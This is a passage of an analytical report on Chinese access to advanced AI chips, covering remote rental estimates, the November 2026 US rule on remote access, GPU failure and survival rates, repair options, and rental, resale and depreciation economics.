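ChinaTalk's median estimate for remote access is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is more than twice its estimate for all the foreign chips China bought lawfully, and more than the 904,000 H100e it estimates for chips made by Chinese companies.

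The estimate combines what is known about individual projects with a guess about the rest. ChinaTalk gave each project a range of possible sizes and combined the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation. The projects include clusters that Chinese companies built or commissioned abroad, such as several by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk used narrow ranges for a few facilities with confirmed chip counts, including one used by the Chinese AI company INF Tech. The project with the largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle.

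ChinaTalk based its ranges for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia on tender documents and other reports, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. The result is proportional to this multiplier, but no public evidence establishes its value. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. It knows least about smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI.

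A separate ChinaTalk analysis estimated China's total computing power from how much is needed to train and run Chinese models. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100e, including chips inside China. This agreement offers some support for the total but doesn't confirm the remote portion, because ChinaTalk could have counted too many rented chips and too few smuggled ones and still reached the right total.

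ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection is weak for a run inside one data center, because the chips there exchange data mainly with one another. An engineer in Beijing can start a run in Johor and download the finished model. Delay would matter much more if a company tried to combine chips at distant sites into one cluster. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle, as a reader of the article pointed out.

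The estimate of about 1 million H100e does not measure the pre-control stock in third countries. It includes chips in the United States, which were never exported, and leaves out chips in Malaysia or Brazil that serve only other customers. ChinaTalk says Southeast Asian projects contribute the most to the estimate and many of them have leading-edge chips.

### Renting chips before November 2026

Until November 2026, US export law generally let foreign data centers rent chips to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning is that the customer receives the results of a calculation, while the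 chip stays where it is and no controlled software or technology is transferred.

In May 2025 the US government warned foreign companies that it might put them on the Entity List if they used their chips to train AI models for Chinese companies and those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning applied even if nobody had violated the export rules, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

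### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, three days after the Bureau announced it. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Companies can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

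The first of its two main controls requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the government considers the risk of diversion higher there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting other officials. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements.

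The second control depends on how a data center uses the chips, and applies to overseas data centers in any country. Anyone who supplies or transfers chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Bureau decides on applications case by case. American cloud companies are not exempt, so Oracle could import chips into Malaysia without a destination license but would need a license under this control to serve ByteDance above the threshold.

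Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips that a data center can rent out before it needs a license:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758 H100s

12,000,000 / 36,000 = 333 B200s

The threshold is equivalent to about 2,400 A100s or 757 H100s. That is low compared with the clusters Chinese companies have built, but it still allows substantial work. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have 2.7 times the threshold's TPP. At the same speed per chip, 757 H100s could complete V3's main training run in about five months.

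A customer could also spread its work among several data centers and stay below the limit at each. The rule partly prevents this by adding together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators if none of them had other Chinese customers. This would work for experiments or for serving models to users, but it would be much less suitable for a single large training run, which needs fast links between all its chips.

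### The exemption for recommender systems

The data center license does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online stores and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. The Bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, which runs TikTok outside China, could benefit considerably. Industry sources told Mustaffa that some Malaysian data centers may escape the rule's effects because they host social media and e-commerce applications.

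The exemption depends on what the customer runs, and the same GPUs can run a video recommender during the day and train a language model at night. An operator therefore has to know what its customer runs as well as who owns the customer. ChinaTalk does not separate recommender systems from other uses, so its estimate doesn't show how much of the rented computing power is exempt.

### How the rule applies to installed chips

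Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the exception in the old opinion on cloud computing without overturning it completely. The Bureau still regulates exports, reexports and in-country transfers of the chip, and now also attaches conditions to the services the chip will provide.

In-country transfer is the most important of these terms for installed chips because it includes a change of end use. If a data center starts providing Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license even though the chips stay in the same racks. This applies even if the current owner took no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster, so it also covers second-hand chips.

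Suppose a Malaysian company that lawfully imported 2,000 H100s in 2024 rents them to customers who train language models. In outline, the rule would affect it as follows:

| What the company does | License required? |
|---|---|
| Continues to serve only customers from countries without a US arms embargo | No |
| Sells 100 H100s to another Malaysian company in 2027 | Yes |
| Starts renting 500 H100s to a Chinese company in 2027 (7.9 million TPP) | No |
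| Increases this to 800 H100s (12.7 million TPP) | Yes, because of the change of use |
| Has rented 800 H100s to a Chinese company since 2025 | Yes, within 90 days, according to the rule |

The last case is data centers that provided more than the threshold to Chinese companies before the rule. They must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days of November 19 (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions".

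### The dispute over earlier deployments

Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. That status matters because General Prohibition Ten, a provision of US export rules, forbids people to use, store, sell or service an item they know was exported illegally. Running an illegally exported chip may therefore be a violation too.

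The Commerce Department holds that existing providers need a license to continue. In the rule's preamble, it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and points out that exporting advanced chips "for" companies based in China already requires a license. The word "for" could be read broadly. If a Malaysian operator ordered 10,000 H100s to fulfill a contract with ByteDance, the department could argue that the seller exported them for a Chinese company, even though ByteDance never owned them.

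Operators have good grounds to dispute such a reading. The 2009 opinion had left such rentals unregulated, and the Bureau writes in the preamble that it is "establishing new restrictions". That would be an odd description if the 2023 requirement had already covered the same arrangements.

The department can reply that the 2009 opinion concerned the rental, while the license requirement concerns the shipment of the chip. This distinction supports the new rule well for chips shipped after November 19. The department also has a reasonable case when a data center takes on a Chinese customer later, since the regulations already counted a change of end use as a transfer. Its case is weakest for chips that arrived before the rule and have served the same Chinese customer throughout, because their use does not change when the rule takes effect.

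Consistent with this weakness, the Bureau threatens existing providers in the preamble with restrictions on future exports but does not say that continuing the service would itself be a violation. It may have chosen this approach because it can refuse new chips to an operator without proving that the operator broke the law.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved its license requirement for the most powerful chips, which was based on where a buyer was headquartered, into the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some sellers were then unsure whether they still needed licenses to ship these chips directly to Chinese-owned companies abroad, such as a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on May 31 that they did.

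The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* that companies may have inadvertently violated the requirement in the intervening year. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, writes in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* that a seller of these chips can be liable without knowing who ultimately owns the customer.

The May guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centers continue to use, store and service their chips "until further notice", as long as they otherwise followed the regulations. It did not define "bona fide". Hogan Lovells takes the guidance to mean that continued use would not violate General Prohibition Ten. Chips shipped without a required license are not pre-control stock, but many of their owners could likewise keep running them for the time being.

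### What "future export restrictions" can do

An operator that plans to buy more Nvidia chips has a strong reason to apply for a license, because the government could refuse to let it buy them if it doesn't. Oracle, for example, needs new chips for its business around the world, so it would risk far more than its cluster in Johor by not applying. The threat is much weaker against a company that already has all the chips it needs for one long contract with a Chinese customer, because it could keep earning money from those chips for as long as they worked.

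The government could increase the pressure by putting such a company on the Entity List. A listing would also restrict American replacement parts, so failed chips would be harder to replace, though working chips would continue to run.

A listing can hurt a company more when the host country helps enforce it. On November 24 the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the list, citing a "significant risk" that they would help divert advanced hardware. Malaysia's trade ministry then had the country's investment agency tell data center operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to Mustaffa. A company that owns its chips but rents the building might have to shut them down or move them, and moving them to another country would be a reexport. An operator with its own building and power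 supply would be less vulnerable.

Lenders may also avoid companies that risk a listing. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects could have trouble getting funding if they depend on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with the US rules. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project expected that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. Both were talking mainly about new projects, and a data center that has already paid for its chips needs lenders less.

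In the rule, the US government also warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, tighten their access to advanced chips or downgrade their status under the export controls. Malaysia has a lot to lose, since the United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026. Johari told data center operators in November that they should comply with the American rules, but his ministry can't easily identify the operators with Chinese customers until it has better records of who owns the chips.

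## How long AI chips keep working

Most AI chips probably work for more than five years. For a stock that no longer grows, what matters is the annual failure rate, the share of working chips that fail permanently in a year. The most commonly cited estimate, 9 percent, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, but it is based on interruptions to a training run rather than dead chips. Later data from Meta and nearly seven years of records from an American supercomputer suggest rates closer to 3 or 4 percent, with large differences between well-cooled and poorly cooled chips.

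### What fails

An accelerator has a large logic die with stacks of memory beside it, on a board with power components and connectors. Any of these parts can fail, and so can the solder joints between them.

Most memory errors do no harm, because error-correcting circuits repair a single wrong bit automatically. They can't repair a double-bit error, which is two wrong bits in the same piece of data. After such an error, an A100 replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare, which it can do up to 512 times. Operators replace a chip if this repeatedly fails.

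*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta's 848 A100s and A40s (the A40 is a less powerful data center chip) had 63,253 errors. About 61 percent were memory errors that the chip failed to contain, and a single GPU produced 99 percent of those. Error counts are therefore a very poor guide to how many chips are broken.

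The other errors on Delta came from several parts of the hardware:

- NVLink connections produced 2,987 errors. The usual causes are faulty chips, bad connectors and poor installation. About a third of these errors did not stop the job, probably because NVLink detects corrupted data and sends it again.
- The server lost contact with a GPU 31 times. Engineers call this "falling off the bus", and it often results from a loose connection or from contacts that repeated heating and cooling have damaged.
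- A small processor that manages the GPU failed to respond 2,136 times. Firmware bugs can cause this, and a reset or reboot usually clears it.
- Communication with the power management unit failed 128 times, nearly always stopping the user's job.

A damaged chip can also give wrong results without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that training large models can bring out hidden defects in chips that would probably pass the manufacturer's stress tests.

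Failures early in a chip's life usually come from defects in manufacturing or installation, and they become rarer as operators remove the bad units. On Delta, most double-bit errors and failed row replacements occurred while operators were still testing the system, when double-bit errors affected six of the 848 GPUs and failed row replacements affected four. Failures from wear become more common the longer a chip runs, as damage from heat, corrosion and temperature changes builds up. The A100s and H800s in China are well past the testing stage, so wear matters more for them.

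### The 9 percent estimate

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, of which it attributes 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory. Over a full year, the same rate would be:

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9.1 percent

*Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article by Shilov in Tom's Hardware, puts the loss over three years at about 27 percent by multiplying the annual rate of 9 percent by three. The loss would actually be 25 percent, because each year's failures come from a smaller number of working chips.

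The count of GPU faults is slightly uncertain. Meta's paper lists 148 faults as 30.1 percent of the 419 interruptions, but 148 would be 35 percent. If the percentage is right, there were 126 faults and the annual rate falls to 8 percent.

More importantly, an interruption means that the training run stopped, not that a chip failed permanently. One faulty chip can stop a run several times, and operators can clear some faults with a reset. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, but the other faulty chips did not necessarily recover, because automated systems also remove faulty servers for later repair. Meta could then replace the broken part and return the server to use, but it doesn't report how often it did so. The period was also short and the H100s were fairly new, so the count probably includes some early failures.

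### Later and larger datasets

Meta has since published a lower rate for a larger training job. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. Of the 678 interruptions they classify, 155 came from the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory and 50 from faulty GPU computation. If each server has eight GPUs, these two causes amount to:

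0.0023 × 365 × (205 / 678) / 8 = 3.2 percent a year

The engineers list 122 interruptions under PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server. Some of these also involved GPUs, and including all of them would raise the rate to 5 percent.

Interruptions can far outnumber faulty machines. In this dataset, Meta traced all 37 interruptions caused by wrong or invalid numerical results to seven servers.

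Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop from 9 to 3 percent to fixes for particular faults and the "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolating a bad GPU prevents further interruptions but leaves the GPU out of service, so the drop does not necessarily mean that Meta's chips became three times as durable. They also report a failure every 18 minutes at a scale of 100,000 GPUs, which is nearly three times the failure rate per server in the smaller job.

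An earlier study, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), covered 24,000 A100s in two research clusters over 11 months. It found 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days in one cluster and 2.34 in the other. If GPUs had caused every failure, the annual failure rates per chip would be 30 and 11 percent. The true rates must be much lower, because the counts include network, storage and other server faults. A driver bug was the main cause of failures on the larger cluster in late 2023, until engineers fixed it.

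Kokolis and colleagues distinguish transient faults from permanent ones, which need repair or replacement. Out of about 3,000 servers, they also found 40 "lemons" that repeatedly caused jobs to fail but had escaped the usual checks. They traced 28 percent of these cases to GPUs. Meta's records of replaced GPUs would be the best evidence on permanent failures, but the study gives only a ratio. Meta swapped GPUs about three times as often in the first cluster as in the second, possibly because the first cluster's workloads were heavier.

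Some evidence points to higher failure rates, particularly for older chips. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), the 384 GPUs that trained BLOOM, an open language model, had one or two failures a week. That would be 14 to 27 percent a year, though the survey does not report how many GPUs were beyond repair. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a report that H100s run twice as long between failures as A100s. If that holds for permanent failures, the failure rates of Meta's H100s are too low to apply to the A100s in China.

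### Titan and Summit

The longest detailed record of how long GPUs last comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs of a much older generation. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes over 100,000 years of combined GPU operation.

Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, examined the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with a double-bit error and 1,127 by falling off the bus. Both events often led the laboratory to replace the GPU, so they are closer to permanent failures than Meta's interruptions are. Dividing them by the total operating time gives a rough average:

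4,220 / 100,000 = 4.2 percent a year

GPUs installed later also contributed to the operating time, but few of them failed.

The average doesn't show how sharply failures varied with age. They became most common at around 3.5 years. According to ORNL's summary of *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, silver sulfide was corroding a tiny resistor on the circuit boards, which began to cause failures in 2016. The main processors of these GPUs may have been undamaged.

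The other 15,099 GPUs had not failed when their records ended, but many of those records ended early. Oak Ridge's data cover more than 30,000 GPUs for Titan's 18,688 positions, so the laboratory brought in over 11,000 replacements, far more than the number of recorded failures. It evidently removed many GPUs that still worked, probably during its overhaul of the circuit boards, so the 78 percent share without a recorded failure isn't a six-year survival rate.

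Cooling made a large difference. Titan's cabinets drew in cold air at the bottom, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, confirms that GPUs in the top cage failed more often than those in the bottom one. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, read survival rates from the original study's charts. In the bottom cage, more than 95 percent of GPUs survived three years. In the coolest positions, more than 90 percent survived six years, an average failure rate of less than 2 percent a year. In the highest positions, only a little over 60 percent survived that long, an average failure rate of about 8 percent a year. Oak Ridge also found that the GPUs it used more heavily failed more often.

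Summit, Titan's successor, had 27,648 Nvidia GPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. The laboratory planned to run it for five years and then added a sixth, according to OLCF (2024), the facility that operated it. Only about 0.5 percent of its servers were idle in the final month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Summit supercomputer gets virtual farewell on Zoom*. Oak Ridge planned to retire it because space for newer machines was limited, not because of widespread GPU failure. Summit's record is good evidence that a large system can stay in heavy use for six years, but weaker evidence about individual chips, since the laboratory could replace those that failed.

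### Amazon's A100s and the one-to-three-year claim

In February 2026 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said the company had never retired an A100 server and that its A100s were sold out, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). Some of those servers could have been about five years old, but Amazon may have replaced GPUs inside them. CoreWeave plans to rent out A100s through 2029, about nine years after the chip's launch, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 Could Remain in Active AI Use Through 2029*.

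A much shorter estimate spread in October 2024, when Tech Fund, an anonymous investor on social media, quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google's parent company as saying that heavily used data center GPUs last one to two years, or three at most. Shilov reported the claim but could not verify the architect's identity. Goedecke suspects the quote came from a service that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions, which would reward confident answers. He also notes that Google has reported running eight-year-old AI chips of its own design at full utilization.

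Meta's data are hard to reconcile with such short lives. If half of all H100s died within two years, at a constant rate, Meta would have lost about 820 of its 16,384 chips in 54 days, but it recorded only 268 interruptions from GPU problems of every kind. H100s could still wear out quickly in their second or third year, but Amazon and CoreWeave still use A100s, which makes it very unlikely that AI chips generally last no more than three years.

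Goedecke also mentions an online comment that a university's GPU cluster had lost less than 20 percent of its chips in six years, which would be under 4 percent a year. The comment is also anonymous, so it deserves little more weight than the architect's claim.

### Survival over several years

If a constant share *f* of the working chips fails each year, the share that still works after *t* years is:

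S(t) = (1 − f)^t

At 3 percent a year, this gives 0.97^5, or 86 percent, after five years. At 9 percent it gives 0.91^5, or 62 percent.

| Years in use | Still working at 3% a year | Still working at 9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 91% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% |
| 5 | 86% | 62% |
| 7 | 81% | 52% |
| 10 | 74% | 39% |

If 9 percent of chips fail each year, half are gone after a little over seven years, compared with about 23 years if 3 percent fail. Even at the higher rate, 57 percent still work after six years, the upper end of the typical lifespan that Epoch AI assumes. Many owners will stop using chips before they fail because newer ones do more work with the same electricity.

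The formula is least reliable for old chips, because the failure rate may rise with age. A calculation based on Titan's first three years would have missed the later failures caused by corroding resistors. A similar defect could be especially damaging in China, where it might affect hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model within a few years of one another. No such defect is known in the A100, A800, H800 or H20.

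### Repair without Nvidia's support

American operators can send a failed chip back to the supplier or buy another. For most owners in China, Nvidia would need a US license to ship a replacement A100, A800, H800 or H20, or to export technology for supporting A100s.

Faults that a reset or software update can clear matter least. Meta ended one series of GPU failures on its A100 clusters with a new driver. Independent repairers can fix some physical damage. Cleaning a connector or replacing a resistor like those on Titan takes skill but no parts from Nvidia. A failed memory stack is much harder to replace because it is inside the same package as the logic die.

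By ChinaTalk's counts, Chinese customers bought about 435,000 A100s, A800s and H800s. If all of them were working and 3 to 9 percent failed each year, between 13,000 and 39,000 would fail annually. Repair shops would have to fix roughly 1,100 to 3,300 a month to keep them all running.

Owners can also strip broken servers for parts. This is valuable because one dead GPU leaves an eight-GPU server incomplete. If failures are independent, the chance that all eight chips survive five years is only 30 percent at a failure rate of 3 percent, and 2 percent at a rate of 9 percent:

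0.97^(8 × 5) = 0.30

0.91^(8 × 5) = 0.02

An owner who started with 1,000 such servers could restore most of them by moving working chips from one to another:

| After five years | At 3% a year | At 9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips, out of 8,000 | 6,870 | 4,990 |
| Servers that still have all eight original chips | 296 | 23 |
| Complete servers after moving chips | 858 | 624 |

Stripping some servers for parts to repair others makes more of the working chips usable for jobs that need a server's full set of eight chips, though it doesn't increase the number of working chips. The dismantled servers also provide memory, power supplies and network cards. The method works best for chips on standard plug-in cards, such as the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought. Chips that attach to a dedicated board take more work to move, and an owner with only a few servers has fewer parts to combine.

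Owners of aging chips can also use them for work that tolerates failures. In Meta's A100 clusters, jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, while jobs on eight GPUs ran for 47.7 days. A Chinese company could run small models on its least reliable servers and reserve the better ones for training. It could also run its chips at lower power, which would slow them but reduce heat, which shortened the lives of Titan's GPUs.

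## What old chips are worth and where they are resold

A chip's economic lifetime is the period in which running it brings in more than it costs, and this can end long before the chip fails. H100 rents rose in 2026, and A100 servers in China tripled in price in just over six months, although many investors had expected old AI chips to become nearly worthless within about three years.

### When to run an old chip and when to replace it

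An A100 draws up to 400 watts. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and cooling adds a quarter to the power, running the chip for an hour costs 5 cents:

0.4 × 1.25 × $0.10 = $0.05

In December 2025 an A100 rented for about $1.35 an hour, according to *AI Chip Lifespans*, an analysis from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, that uses data from the price tracker Silicon Data. Rents could fall by 96 percent from that level and still cover the electricity. The owner also pays for staff, building space and the rest of the server, but even if these brought the total to 50 cents an hour, running the chip would be worthwhile until rents had fallen by 63 percent. The original purchase price doesn't affect this decision, because the owner can't get that money back by turning the chip off.

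The decision changes when a data center has no spare power or space, because an old chip then takes up capacity that a newer one could use to earn more. The table uses late November 2026 rents from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Chip | Maximum power (watts) | Rent per hour | Rent per hour for each kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | $2.95 | $4.21 |
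| H200 | 700 | $6.88 | $9.83 |
| B200 | 1,000 | $9.52 | $9.52 |

An owner with spare power should keep the H100s and add B200s. An owner with only one megawatt for chips has to choose between about 1,430 H100s, which together earn $4,200 an hour, and 1,000 B200s, which together earn $9,500. If every chip is always rented, the B200s earn $46 million more a year.

Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, a survey of the second-hand market written for the mining-services firm Luxor, puts a new eight-B300 server at about $500,000, or $62,500 per chip. Even if the B200s cost that much, they would pay for themselves in about 16 months. The owner could also recover $27 million to $32 million by selling the H100s, since used eight-chip H100 servers cost $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026.

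H200 owners had no such reason to switch, because their chips earned slightly more per kilowatt than B200s. That advantage may not last, since the H200's rental price had jumped 15 percent in a week.

### Rental prices

H100 rents fell by 70 percent or more between 2023 and late 2025, then partly recovered. No single public series covers the whole period. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year contracts, because providers rent out most chips for six months or longer. The Korean news story *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) cites hourly prices from the trading platform Ornn. Advertised prices are higher than what renters actually pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 in an index of transactions.

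| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $7 to $10 | Cloud prices at launch | Philpot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data index | Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn | 정 |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transaction index | EconoTimes |
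| Late November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied price | EconoTimes |

A100 rents appear to have been steadier. In 2024 an eight-chip server in the United States rented for about $10 an hour, or $1.25 per chip, close to the $1.35 charged in December 2025. Philpot found providers charging between $1.29 and $3.43 in early 2026.

SemiAnalysis attributes the recovery in H100 rents to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. Memory prices also rose sharply, which made new servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or abandon purchases. By March 2026 providers had sold out of every type of GPU for short-term rental, and some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. In September companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newest chips were still turning to the H100.

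### Second-hand prices

Reported prices for a used A100 differ by a factor of ten. Philpot found listings in early 2026 from $7,800 for a refurbished 40-gigabyte chip to $18,900 for an 80-gigabyte card, but also a board with eight A100s on eBay for $14,500, or about $1,800 per chip. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article by the reseller Standard Mobile Company, gives a range of $2,800 to $4,500.

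Asking prices tend to exceed what buyers pay, and private deals rarely become public. Prices also depend on condition. Refurbished chips have passed tests and may carry a warranty, while used chips are usually sold as is.

At the lower prices, chips are surprisingly cheap relative to what they rent for. A buyer who paid $4,500 for an A100, rented it out constantly at $1.35 an hour and spent 50 cents an hour to run it would recover the price in about seven months. Most buyers can't do this as easily, because they also need a server, a network, power and customers. They may also expect rents to fall.

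Used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the mid-2024 shortage, more than new ones, before prices dropped. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, a newsletter article from July 2026, says the H100 had kept nearly 80 percent of its original value. Server prices from earlier in 2026 suggest a larger loss. A new eight-chip server cost about $311,000, based on Epoch AI's average chip price for 2024 plus 38 percent for the other parts. A used one priced at $150,000 to $180,000 had kept 48 to 58 percent of that.

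### The dispute over depreciation

Companies depreciate chips, which means they spread a chip's cost over its expected useful life. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to a company's reported expenses if the company expects to use it for six years, and $10,000 if it expects three. A longer estimate therefore raises reported profits in the early years.

Between 2020 and 2024, the largest cloud companies raised their estimates of how long their servers would last from three or four years to five or six. In 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half. Among smaller AI cloud companies, Nebius uses four years, Lambda five and CoreWeave six.

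The investor Michael Burry argues that chips are economically useful for only two or three years. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In DSHR's Blog (2025), David Rosenthal, an early Nvidia employee, compares AI chips to bitcoin mining machines. Miners depreciated their machines over five years, although by one estimate more efficient models made them uneconomic after 16 months. The comparison has limits because a mining machine can perform only one kind of calculation, while a GPU can move from training to inference.

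Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates estimates that AI chips have an economic life of about three years. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports his figures for an H100, which makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year and a loss of more than $4,400 in its fourth. Brightman includes the purchase price and the cost of capital in the expenses, so an owner can still gain by running a chip that makes a loss by this measure.

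The fourth-year loss of $4,400 also looks out of date. At late November 2026 rental rates, an H100 in constant use would bring in $25,800 a year. Its owner would lose that much only if annual costs were about $30,000, roughly the price of a new H100.

### Whether the resale market can support long lifetimes

Nvidia has answered critics by pointing out that other customers buy and use old chips. SiliconANGLE calls this a "value cascade", in which a chip is used for two years to train large models, then for two years to answer users' requests, and then for two more on work that can wait, such as analyzing data in bulk.

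In *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton argues that the resale market is too thin to justify depreciating chips over five or six years. Nvidia's sales have grown much faster than the number of companies that could buy its old chips. Most businesses rent computing power instead of running their own hardware, and the companies with enough power and cooling to run used chips are largely the same ones that would be selling them. Nvidia also releases a new generation about every year, so buyers may not absorb one wave of used chips before the next arrives.

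Kshirsagar treats rents as a test of the argument, since renting an old chip is the main alternative to buying one. In December 2025 he concluded that A100 and H100 rents had fallen to operating costs plus a small margin. That seems too pessimistic even for the time. Electricity for an H100 costs about 9 cents an hour on the assumptions used above, so other running costs would have had to be nearly $2 an hour for a rent of $2.10 to leave only a small margin, and he doesn't itemize those costs. Rents then rose, which by his test is evidence of stronger demand for old chips.

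He also expected Blackwell chips to make H100s uneconomic in data centers with limited power, citing an estimate that Blackwell chips are 25 times as efficient. Their advantage depends heavily on the task. IFP examined Nvidia's claim that Blackwell is 30 times faster at inference and found that it compared the best conditions for Blackwell with the worst for Hopper. IFP estimated that, per dollar, the two perform about the same on many inference tasks and Blackwell has at most a fivefold advantage.

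Other evidence suggests longer lifetimes. Microsoft's cloud service retired three older Nvidia models in 2023, seven to nine years after their release, although it may have installed many of the chips later. CoreWeave rented out H100s again at 95 percent of the original price when contracts expired. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes someone from an early AI cloud company as saying that the company's fleet includes GPUs whose cost it has fully written off. Ma quotes analysts at Alpine Macro as saying that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as when it was new.

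The resale market has also grown. Compute Exchange, an American marketplace, opened a service for used GPUs in July 2026 and reported requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). These were requests, not completed sales, so they are only partial evidence against the objection that there are too few buyers.

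None of this shows what would happen to the market in a glut. Cloud companies have kept most of their Hopper chips because customers still want them, and the millions of chips sold since 2023 have not yet reached the resale market all at once. The analyst Azeem Azhar found that AI computing outside China earned $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while depreciation was $21 billion. Blockworks notes that this leaves little margin, and the calculation excludes financing costs. A lifespan of five or six years looked reasonable in late 2026, but that estimate depends on demand continuing to exceed the supply of new chips.

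Old chips stop being useful for some kinds of work sooner than others. IFP found that developers trained leading models on each recent generation of chips for about four years. By that measure, the A100's time in that role ended around 2024. IFP expects the period to shorten as Nvidia releases new generations more often. The remaining economic lifetime of most pre-control chips therefore depends on their use for inference, smaller training runs and research.

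### The second-hand market in China

BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Chinese law does not forbid buying, selling or repairing Nvidia GPUs, though traders were reluctant to give their names. American law can still require a license for such a sale, which counts as an in-country transfer.

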